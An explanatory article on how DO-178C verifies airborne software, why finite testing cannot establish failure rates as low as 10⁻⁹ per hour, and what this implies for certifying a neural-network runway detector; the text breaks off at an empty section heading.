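# Why testing cannot show that a neural-network component is free of errors, and how DO-178C verifies airborne software

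## Airborne software, failure targets and neural-network components

DO-178C (*Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*) is the main guidance that manufacturers follow to get software approved for civil aircraft. RTCA, an American body that writes aviation standards, published it in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the same guidance as ED-12C a month later. It is based on the premise that testing cannot, in general, show that software is free of errors. Developers who follow it therefore also review and analyse their work, keep records linking each requirement to its code and tests, and measure how much of the code the tests exercised.

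Those checks suit programs that people write from requirements. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, and its developers usually judge it by its score on examples held out of training. How far that score can replace the other checks depends on how much confidence a regulator wants, which in aviation depends on what would happen if the component failed.

### Failure conditions and probability targets

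For large aeroplanes, section 25.1309 of the US federal airworthiness standards requires failures with worse effects to be rarer. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets out how a manufacturer can show this. Its basic unit is the failure condition, a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors, considered together with the phase of flight, the weather and outside events. Engineers list the functions of the aircraft and its systems, work out what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong, and put each outcome in one of five classes. The table gives the FAA's target and the DO-178C software level for each class.

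| Class | Typical effect | Allowed likelihood | Average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less (no calculation needed) | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
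| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

An autopilot may rely on a function that tells it where the runway is during an approach. If the function stops reporting a position five kilometres out in clear weather, the pilots take over and land by eye, and the failure might be classed as minor or major. If it reports a position well to one side of the runway, and the autopilot follows that position to the ground before anyone notices, the failure is catastrophic. Rushby (2011) notes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that malfunction and unintended function (behaviour that no requirement asks for) are often more serious than loss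 of function. At this stage, the same outcome gets the same class whether the position comes from a radio receiver, a hand-written program or a neural network.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ dates back to Concorde. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They therefore allowed a total of 10⁻⁷ catastrophic system failures per flight hour. Checking that total by adding up every hazard on the aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

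Rushby derives the same figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour in another way. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, then the rate of each condition must stay near 10⁻⁹ per hour for none to occur during the fleet's lifetime. The figure has not changed, although the assumptions are dated because recent aircraft types run to thousands of aeroplanes and fly more hours over longer lives.

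The FAA treats the calculated probability of a failure as an aid to engineering judgement. A calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The rule also prohibits any single failure from leading to a catastrophe, normally even if that failure is improbable. A manufacturer therefore could not let a landing depend on one runway-finding component whose undetected mistake would destroy the aircraft, even if that component had a good record.

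### Why software gets a level and not a failure rate

Many hardware parts, such as pumps and relays, wear out or break at rates that engineers can measure by observing many copies over a long time. An analyst can then combine those rates. In one of the FAA's examples, a part has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having already failed unnoticed, and its backup fails about once in a million hours. The chance of losing both is then about 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

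Software fails when a particular input exposes a design mistake, not because it wears out. Suppose a programmer has to compute the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's, and forgets that compass headings start again from zero at north. That mistake is an *error*. The resulting defect in the product, a line of code that subtracts one heading from the other without allowing for the jump, is a *fault*. It has no effect on approaches to runways that point south or east. But when an aircraft on a heading of 359° approaches a runway on 001°, the program computes a difference of 358° instead of 2°, and the autopilot turns the wrong way. This is a *failure*, because the product does not do what it should. Every aircraft with the same program will fail in the same way on the same approach, so a second identical computer gives no protection.

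Such a program does have a kind of failure rate, which is how often flights supply the inputs that trigger its faults. But to calculate that rate in advance, the developers would have to know which faults remain, and they would remove any they knew about. For this reason, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), since replaced by the 2024 edition, excluded software from its probability methods, stating that "it is not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after development and test. It directed manufacturers to the then-current edition of DO-178 instead.

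The 2024 circular describes the same approach in more general terms. For a simple system, the FAA still accepts exhaustive testing and direct inspection as ways to find design errors. For a complex or highly integrated system, nobody can list all the states, or there would be too many tests to run. The manufacturer may then use *development assurance*, which is planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that errors in requirements, design and implementation have been found and corrected. How rigorous this work must be depends on how severe the possible effects are.

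DO-178 sets the rigour required of software by level, from A to E. By Rushby's count, the 1992 edition had 66 objectives for Level A, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C, 28 for Level D and none for Level E. People outside the development team had to check that some of these were met. The permitted failure rate is a hundred times lower for catastrophic failures (Level A) than for hazardous ones (Level B), but Level A had only one more objective, along with more independent checking.

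Rushby calls it a conundrum that the targets are failure rates while the objectives all concern correctness, because it is not obvious how more evidence of correctness makes failures rarer by any particular factor. He found that the question had received little attention, and the guidance he examined contains no explicit argument that settles it. Nobody has shown by observation that a program approved at Level A fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, so the regulator has accepted a degree of care in place of a measured failure rate.

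### Where DO-178C sits and what force it has

Regulators certify aircraft software only as part of an aircraft or an engine. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes the order of work. Engineers specify the functions of the aircraft and allocate them to systems. They assess the hazards with ARP4761A, a safety assessment guideline, and design the system with ARP4754B, a system development guideline that covers architecture, redundancy and the assignment of levels. This work produces requirements for individual items. DO-178C then applies to the software items, and a sister document, DO-254, applies to complex electronic hardware.

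Above that boundary, engineers analyse what could harm the aircraft and change the design accordingly. Below it, Rushby explains, they give the component requirements and demand that the implementation satisfy them, rather than further refining the component's internal design for safety.

*Validation* checks that the requirements are complete and right for the aircraft, while *verification* checks that the output of each development step meets the requirements set for it. A program that computes the runway's position exactly as its requirements prescribe passes verification even if those requirements overlook sloping runways. DO-178C is mostly about verification and relies on the system-level work to get the requirements right.

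The first DO-178 appeared in 1982, followed by revision A in 1985 and revision B in 1992, according to *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA. Revision B was a complete rewrite that expanded the set of levels based on the worst effect the software could have. The committee that wrote revision C between 2005 and 2011 was instructed to stay compatible with B where possible, so C mainly corrects and clarifies. It also adds a section that follows a software error step by step until it becomes a failure condition of the whole aircraft, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). New supplements cover formal methods (mathematical proof about software), object-oriented programming and model-based development. None covers machine learning, which was not yet a serious prospect for airborne systems at the time.

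The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as an acceptable means of showing compliance with the airworthiness rules, "but not the only means". A manufacturer that chooses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position in its *AMC 20-115D* (2017), and adds that any alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and needs the agency's approval.

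In principle, this allows for components that do not fit DO-178C, but the manufacturer has to argue equivalence to DO-178C, which mostly does not state what each objective is for. Rushby raised this difficulty about revision B.

### A neural network that finds the runway

Aircraft today find the runway in poor visibility mainly by using radio beams from the ground or satellite positioning. A camera on the aircraft could supplement these aids or perhaps replace them. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a project of French research institutes with Airbus and Thales, divides the task into three stages. First, a neural network draws a box around the runway in the camera image. The second stage uses only the part of the image near the box to locate the runway's four corners and some of its outlines. The third computes the aircraft's position relative to the runway from those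 points. A mistake in the first stage carries through to the others, and *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) warns that it could compromise the whole landing guidance.

A programmer can write the last stage from a geometric formula, but no comparable formula exists for the first. An engineer can require that the box enclose the runway to within some tolerance, but cannot write down which patterns among a million pixels make up a runway in every light and against every landscape. More generally, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) write in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers mostly turn to learning where they cannot give a full specification, because a network can learn from examples instead.

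The network itself is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The image enters as a list of numbers, *x*, and passes through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers *W*, adds another list *b*, and replaces negative results with zero:

*y* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*)

The result *y* is the input to the next layer, and the last layer gives the coordinates of the box. The entries of *W* and *b* in all the layers are the network's parameters, which engineers loosely call its *weights*. A network may have millions of them.

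Training sets the values of the weights. The developers start with weights that do not yet produce the right boxes, run the network on an image for which they know the right box, and measure the error. An algorithm then works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all of them slightly. After many repetitions over a large set of images, the boxes come out close to the right ones. The developers then freeze the weights and install the network. Running it on new images is called *inference*. Some systems go on learning in operation, but *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) leaves those aside because they add complexity, and the network here has fixed weights too. Like ordinary software, the network does not wear out, and particular inputs trigger its failures.

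The component installed on the aircraft therefore has two parts, an *inference program* and a set of *weights*. Engineers write the inference program, which loads the weights and carries out the multiplications and additions. It is short and regular, and they can state requirements for it, review it and test it much as they would any other code. They do not write the weights, which, as Dmitriev and colleagues stress, determine the network's behaviour. With different weights, the same program could detect vehicles instead of runways. If the network wrongly classifies a motorway as a runway, the inference program may still have done every calculation correctly and need no changes.

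Since the requirements cannot specify the network's behaviour in detail, it is important to state the conditions in which it is supposed to work. EASA calls these the *operational design domain* (ODD), which Dario and colleagues quote as the operating conditions under which a learned component "is specifically designed to function as intended". In the ODD given by Bougacha and colleagues, the aircraft is between 6,000 and 280 metres short of the runway threshold, no more than 3° to either side of the approach path, and descending along a line between 1.8° and 5.2° below the horizontal. The permitted ranges of roll and yaw narrow as it gets closer. The weather is good, and the runway has the striped threshold markings usual at large airports.

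Within these limits, they generated about 110,000 images of runways at about 260 major airports, using three sources of satellite imagery and two flight simulators. None of these sources supplied usable coordinates for the runway corners, so the team worked them out from each source's overhead views, using a separate network trained to find the threshold markings. A program could then label the images automatically. Images from about half the airports went into the training set. The rest became the *held-out data*, which developers use to measure the finished network's performance. The team split the data by airport so that no runway in the test had appeared in training.

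## What a finite number of tests can show

A developer can test a runway-finding network on only a finite number of held-out images, but wants to draw a conclusion about every image the camera will ever take. Programmers had long faced the same problem with hand-written code. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence", and DO-178C contains a similar sentence. Dijkstra derived his remark from some arithmetic, which also shows when the remark does not apply.

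### Testing every input

Dijkstra's university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Each number can take 2²⁷ values, so there are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, or about 18 million billion. Each one took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be correct.

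If a program has few enough possible inputs, a tester can try them all and so prove that it handles each one correctly. For example, a program that computes the angle between an aircraft's heading and the runway's, both in whole degrees, has 360 × 360 = 129,600 possible pairs of inputs. A computer can test them all in a moment, and the test of 359° and 001° will fail if the programmer forgot that headings start again at north.

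Testing every possible input quickly becomes impractical as the inputs get larger. Two 16-bit inputs have 2³² possible combinations, which take about four seconds to test at a billion tests a second. Two 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴, which would take about 585 years at the same rate. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible images, a figure with more than 362,000 digits. Most of them are noise that no camera would produce, but nobody can list the rest. Programs that remember earlier inputs are even harder to test exhaustively, because the tester would have to try every sequence of inputs. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, regard the cases where exhaustive testing is possible as very rare.

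In other kinds of engineering, a few tests can cover the cases between them. For example, a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that software lacks this continuity. The faulty heading program gives the right answer for an aircraft on 002° approaching a runway on 001°, but a wildly wrong one if the aircraft is on 359°.

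Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the program's internal structure, and cannot treat the program as a black box by looking only at its inputs and outputs. He added that large programs need very reliable parts. If each of *N* parts is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with probability *p*ᴺ. For example, a program made of a thousand parts, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has only a 37% chance of being correct.

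### From passed tests to a failure rate

"This program has no errors" and "this program fails less than once in a million hours" are different claims, though people often confuse them. The heading program has an error, but an airline whose runways all point south could fly it for thirty years without a failure, so the second claim may be true for that airline even though the first is false. A single failed test refutes the first claim, and passed tests cannot establish it unless they cover every input. The second claim is statistical, so a sample can support it.

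Suppose that a program fails on a randomly chosen input with an unknown probability *p*, and that it has passed *N* tests out of *N*. The chance of passing one test is 1 − *p*, so the chance of passing all of them is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, and therefore

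*p* ≈ 3/*N*

If a program passes all *N* tests, statisticians state with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 3/*N*. This means a program with a higher failure probability would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*N*. If one test fails and the developers don't change the program, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/*N*.

The same reasoning works for hours of operation. To support a failure rate below *r* per hour with 95% confidence, a program has to run for about 3/*r* hours without failing. The table applies this to the FAA's three strictest targets.

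| Failure condition | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | On one computer | On 1,000 computers at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

### What the bound takes for granted

Multiplying (1 − *p*) by itself *N* times is correct only if the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the probability that the next will fail. A thousand consecutive camera frames from one approach are closer to a single test than to a thousand. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine the effect of dependence using a model with a second parameter for the chance that one failure follows another. In the extreme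 case, every test after the first repeats its outcome, so a program with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ has a 0.9999 probability of passing all the tests, whether there are ten or ten million.

They also consider an assessor who thinks the tests are probably independent but allows a 5% chance that the outcomes cluster, and who interprets all remaining uncertainty pessimistically. As failure-free tests accumulate, this assessor's confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴ first rises, then falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes begins to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the tester is overlooking failures. The example is deliberately a worst case, but it shows that conclusions drawn from a long failure-free record can depend heavily on an assumption of independence that nobody has checked.

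Each kind of input must also be as frequent in testing as it would be in operation. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. A hundred thousand simulated approaches to runways that face south would not reveal the heading program's fault. Deliberately choosing awkward inputs, such as values at the edge of a permitted range, is a good way to find errors, but the proportion of such tests that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate in service.

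Each test also needs a person or a program, called a *test oracle*, to decide whether the output is right. The bound assumes that the oracle never makes a mistake. If it misses half of all failures at random, the bound doubles to about 6/*N*. The problem is worse if the oracle makes the same mistake as the program. For example, a tester might check the heading program against a second program whose author also forgot the jump at north, and both would give the same wrong answers.

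The oracle for a multiplication can be another calculation, but a person or another program has to supply the correct box for a runway image. A separate network helped label the LARD 2.0 images, so its errors could end up in the answers developers use to judge a detector. Checking outputs also takes time. Butler and Finelli (1993) note in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that this often makes a test take much longer than running the program.

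The bound applies only to the version that passed the tests. A developer who repairs a fault may introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make the program. The only way they found to gain confidence in a repair is to run the new version for a long time.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives figures for a cautious rule that Littlewood and Wright proposed in 1997. When software is repaired after a failure, the rule still counts the failure and does not assume that the repair made the software more reliable. The paper's example is software that acts only on demand, such as a system that shuts down a reactor. To show a 99% chance that it will handle its next 46 demands without failing, it must first handle 4,602 without failing. If it fails once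 during testing, the total rises to 9,229 demands, and after two failures it rises to 13,855. Retraining a neural network is a drastic repair because it can change every weight at once.

### Why testing falls short for life-critical software

Butler and Finelli of NASA asked whether any statistical method could confirm the failure rates that aviation requires. If a program handles *K* inputs an hour and fails on each with probability *p*, its chance of failing within *t* hours is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷᵗ. A flight-control program handles at least ten inputs a second. For its chance of failure on a ten-hour flight to be at most 10⁻⁹, *p* can be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

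Such a program would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

*Reliability growth models* are meant to shorten testing by extrapolating from past repairs. Developers test a program, fix each fault that appears, record how long the program runs between failures, and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aviation target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal running speed. For five other programs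 in the experiment, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down so much because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and get fixed. The remaining faults are rarer, so each repair brings less improvement. In their data from a command and control system, the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

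Testing is much more useful when the reliability target is less strict. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. According to Bishop and colleagues, the experts could not agree that the evidence justified this figure. The plant also had a simpler hardware backup, and a review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough for the software. The regulators accepted that figure based on the development process and extensive analysis of the program. Testing with realistic demands later supported it with high confidence. Showing a failure rate this low with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure.

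Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that in that case, a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for slow systems that developers can test quickly, though flight control is not such a system. If a program receives one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years.

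Computing has become far cheaper since 1993. Ten thousand computers that each simulate flight at a hundred times real speed would accumulate three billion hours in about four months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster machines have made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but argue that other doubts then matter more, especially whether the simulation equipment and the oracle can be completely trusted.

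This is a serious restriction when the target is 10⁻⁹. Suppose the simulator leaves out a kind of weather that aircraft meet in one flight hour in a million. A program that always fails in that weather could complete all three billion simulated hours without a failure, yet in service it would fail about once in a million hours, a thousand times the target rate. To avoid this, the developers would have to know even the very rare operating conditions, and they could not learn about those from the simulator.

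Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ that some readers attribute to them. They say the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it. A few lines of code that shut down a reactor, for example, are very different from an air traffic control network.

### What one has to believe before the tests

All the calculations so far use only the test results. An assessor usually knows more, such as how simple the program is and how its developers checked it. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. The assessor describes the uncertainty about the failure rate before testing as a probability distribution, called the *prior*. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the test results to give an updated distribution, the *posterior*.

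In their 1993 paper Littlewood and Strigini first considered an assessor with no useful prior knowledge. They represented this with a flat prior, which favours no failure rate λ over any other. If the rate is λ, the chance of running for *t*₀ hours without failure is e^(−λ*t*₀). The posterior density is therefore *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀), and averaging over it gives the chance of surviving another *t* hours:

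*R*(*t*) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* = *t*₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, and a 1 in 11 chance of running for another 10,000. An assessor who wants an even chance of a further 10⁹ failure-free hours would first have to observe 10⁹ failure-free hours.

They then worked out what an assessor must already believe to conclude, from 1,000 hours without failure, that the program has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the assessor had to give it a 46% chance before the test began, so the 1,000 hours added only four percentage points. A strong prior belief can be reasonable, but it needs its own evidence.

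Experts find it hard to state a complete prior, but they may be able to commit to one or two facts about it. Bishop and colleagues developed a method, now known as *conservative Bayesian inference*, that needs only those facts. It uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the worst result. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than 5 in 10,000 demands, and will say nothing more. Before any tests, the worst case is that the system always fails if the expert is wrong, which gives an overall failure probability of about 1 in 100. After only 50 demands without a failure, the worst case falls to about 5.7 in 10,000, because a system with a high failure rate would very probably have failed by then.

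However many demands the system handles, this worst case never drops below the expert's original 5 in 10,000. To go lower, the expert has to add another kind of belief, namely that the program may have no faults at all and so never fail. Call the probability of this θ. Suppose the program has handled *k* demands without failing, and the question is whether it will handle *m* more. If it does have faults, it fails on each demand with some unknown probability *q*. The chance that it handles the next *m* demands is then

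[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)ᵏ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)ᵏ]

The conservative assessor picks the *q* that minimizes this chance. When *m* equals *k*, the worst *q* gives a program about an even chance of passing the tests, and such a program is quite likely to fail soon afterwards. The table compares the guaranteed chance with the result from a flat prior.

| Belief before testing | Chance of handling as many demands again | Chance of handling ten times as many |
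|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 50% | 9% |
| 90% chance of no faults, otherwise worst case | 97% | 93% |

If θ, the probability that the program is fault-free, is 90%, the probability that it runs without failure never falls below 90%, however long it operates. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A program that is 90% likely to be fault-free gives the fleet roughly the same chance of a failure. This approach doesn't require three billion hours of tests, although somebody has to justify the 90%. Some testing is still necessary because the program, if it does have faults, could fail as often as every week.

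The result depends heavily on what the assessor is prepared to state. Salako and Muhammad took the flat prior behind the figure of 4,602 demands, kept only the probabilities it gives to three ranges of failure probability, and assumed the worst about everything else. Three different claims that had each required 4,602 failure-free demands then required between about 39,000 and 52,000. They still consider the very highest reliability often infeasible to demonstrate. A single failure rules out the possibility that the program is fault-free. If the assessor has stated only θ, the guaranteed chance of future success then drops to zero, because the assessor has set no limit on how likely a faulty program is to fail.

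The prior must come from something other than the tests that will update it, or the assessor would count the same evidence twice. Bishop and colleagues suggest that it could come from a program's very simple function and simple design, together with some formal verification that the program is correct. An expert could reasonably say that the developers of such a program may have got it completely right. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find this easier to defend than a claim that a complex program certainly has faults but hardly ever fails.

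Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that reviews, analyses and other good practice are evidence that a program may be free of errors, because they aim to avoid and remove them. Such practice is not direct evidence that a program with errors fails less than, say, once in 10⁷ hours. This may resolve Rushby's conundrum, because more thorough checking could raise θ, which would make failure during the life of the fleet less likely.

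Data is lacking on how much any given practice raises the probability that a program is fault-free. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a property that developers had "proved" turned out to be false. A good track record raises confidence only slowly. By their 1993 calculation, if nothing is known about a method beforehand and it has succeeded on *n* projects out of *n*, its probability of succeeding on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes give 90%, and 98 are needed for 99%. Each success would have to be a fault-free program, which tests cannot establish.

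This approach probably won't work for neural networks. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt that a perfect network exists for any real-world task, since failures are too easy to find. If a runway detector has already missed runways in its own held-out images, θ is zero. Testing can still, in principle, put an upper limit on its failure probability, which the paper defines as the probability that a network is wrong on an input drawn from operation. This is the same quantity as *p* in the 3/*N* bound. But the tests alone must then support the whole claim about how often the detector fails, so its developers need enough tests that are representative, independent and correctly labelled.

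## How DO-178C combines reviews, analyses and tests

Section 6.0 of DO-178C, which introduces the guidance on software verification, includes the sentence "Testing, in general, cannot show the absence of errors" (quoted from *RTCA DO-178C 机载系统和设备认证中的软件注意事项*, an online copy of the section in Chinese and English). DO-178C therefore uses "verify" where it might have used "test", and verifying usually means combining reviews, analyses and tests. The words "in general" allow for an exception for small programs whose inputs a tester can try one by one, and the FAA's outline of the document lists exhaustive input testing among the alternative methods in section 12.3.

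*Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes between reviews, analyses and tests. In a review, an engineer reads a document or code and judges whether it is correct. An analysis gives a repeatable result, such as the longest time the program could take to respond. A test runs the program and compares its output with the expected one. Developers review and analyse the requirements, the design and the source code, and they test the finished program. They need the earlier checks because a tester who works from a wrong requirement will expect the wrong output, and a program that produces it will pass.

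### From a system requirement to a running program

As an example, consider a hypothetical warning system for straight-in approaches. Its system requirement is to alert the pilots within one second if the aircraft is less than 500 feet above the ground and its heading differs from the runway's by more than 10°.

Software engineers first turn this into *high-level requirements*, which state what the software must do. They use these to develop *low-level requirements*, which are detailed enough to code from, and a *software architecture*, which divides the program into components and defines how data passes between them. Programmers then write the source code, and a compiler translates it into the *executable object code* that runs on the aircraft. Developers check every product against the one before it and for faults of its own. The table follows the diagrams in Brown and colleagues' paper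 and in *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013).

| Product | Checks against earlier products | Checks on the product itself | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | Comply with system requirements and trace to them | Accurate, consistent, verifiable, suited to the target computer, written to the project's standards, with accurate algorithms | Review and analysis |
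| Low-level requirements | Comply with high-level requirements and trace to them | The same | Review and analysis |
| Architecture | Compatible with high-level requirements | Consistent, verifiable, suited to the target computer, written to standards, with components properly kept apart | Review and analysis |
| Source code | Complies with low-level requirements and architecture, and traces to the requirements | Accurate, consistent, verifiable, written to standards | Review and analysis |
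| Executable object code | Complies with high-level and low-level requirements, and is robust | Suited to the target computer; complete and correctly built | Mostly test |

Suppose the warning system receives ten readings a second. The engineers write a high-level requirement to set the alert when the height is below 500 feet and the heading difference exceeds 10° in five consecutive readings. A reviewer compares this with the system requirement to catch anything lost or changed. Five readings take half a second, which leaves time to sound the alert, but requiring fifty would make the alert at least four seconds late. The check for consistency would catch another requirement that silences all alerts below 600 feet. The check for verifiability would catch a requirement to alert the pilots "promptly", because nobody could write a test for it. The system requirement does not mention the rule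 about five readings, so the engineers must report it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

The low-level requirements describe how to compute the heading difference: subtract one heading from the other, drop any minus sign and, if the result is more than 180°, subtract it from 360°. For headings of 359° and 001°, the first subtraction gives 358° and the last gives 2°. Leaving out the last step would repeat the mistake in the faulty heading program. The review of algorithms is a good opportunity to catch this, because DO-178C tells reviewers to look at the algorithms' behaviour "especially in the area of discontinuities", and the jump from 359° to zero is a discontinuity. The architecture needs a different kind of check, because if one component passes on the heading only every two seconds, the alert will be late even if every calculation is right.

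Reviewers compare the source code with the low-level requirements to find errors, such as a limit of 100° where the requirement is 10°. They can also use analysis tools. Airbus, for example, uses them to compute the worst-case running time and memory use of its programs from the executable code.

The last step introduces errors that reading the source code cannot reveal. The compiler may translate a statement wrongly, or the real height sensor may send metres to a program written for feet. Moy and Ledinot note that developers rarely prove the compiler itself trustworthy, because it takes too much work. Developers instead rely on several overlapping checks of its output, including tests on the real hardware.

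### Tests written from requirements

Testers must derive their tests from the requirements and not from the structure of the code, as *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) explains. One common technique is to group inputs that a requirement treats alike and test a few from each group. Another is to test values on either side of a limit. Both would produce tests like these for the warning system, with each input held for five readings:

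| Height | Aircraft heading | Runway heading | Expected result | What the test probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ft | 170° | 180° | No alert | Exactly at the angle limit |
| 400 ft | 169° | 180° | Alert | Just past the angle limit |
| 500 ft | 150° | 180° | No alert | Exactly at the height limit |
| 499 ft | 150° | 180° | Alert | Just below the height limit |
| 400 ft | 359° | 001° | No alert | Headings on either side of north |
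| 400 ft | 400° | 180° | Fault message | A heading that cannot exist |
| 400 ft | None | 180° | Fault message | A failed sensor |

The first five are *normal-range* tests, which use inputs the program should expect. The other two are *robustness* tests. DO-178C, as quoted by Moy and Ledinot, defines robustness as how far software can "continue to operate correctly despite abnormal inputs and conditions". To write a robustness test, the tester has to know what the program should do with an abnormal input, such as a heading of 400°. If no requirement covers that input, the tester has found a gap in the requirements before running the test.

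*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) reproduces the official reasons for not writing tests from the code. A tester who starts from the code tends to accept whatever it does as the expected result, and has no way to notice a requirement that the programmer never implemented. If the programmer left out a required fault message, for example, nothing in the code would prompt a test for it.

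Testing takes place at three scales. Low-level tests exercise a single component, such as the function that computes the heading difference. Software integration tests check that the components work together. Hardware/software integration tests run the program on the target computer, which is the type the aircraft will carry. There, testers can check whether the alert sounds within a second while the computer is busy with other work.

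The developers then check that every requirement has test cases, and that these cover both normal and abnormal conditions. But Hayhurst and colleagues explain that tests can cover every requirement without testing the software thoroughly. The requirements may leave out some of the program's behaviour or describe it too coarsely, and a tester working from them won't be led to a function that nobody asked for. Developers of software at Level C and above therefore also measure how much of the code the tests exercised.

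According to Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* (2012), tests under DO-178C should demonstrate both that the software satisfies its requirements and that errors which could lead to unacceptable failure conditions have been removed. The second purpose makes sense only if reviews and analyses support the tests.

The 3/*N* bound also does not apply to these tests, because testers who follow DO-178C deliberately choose limit values and broken sensors instead of a typical mix of inputs. The tests are meant to find errors, and their value depends on how well the testers chose them.

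### What each level adds

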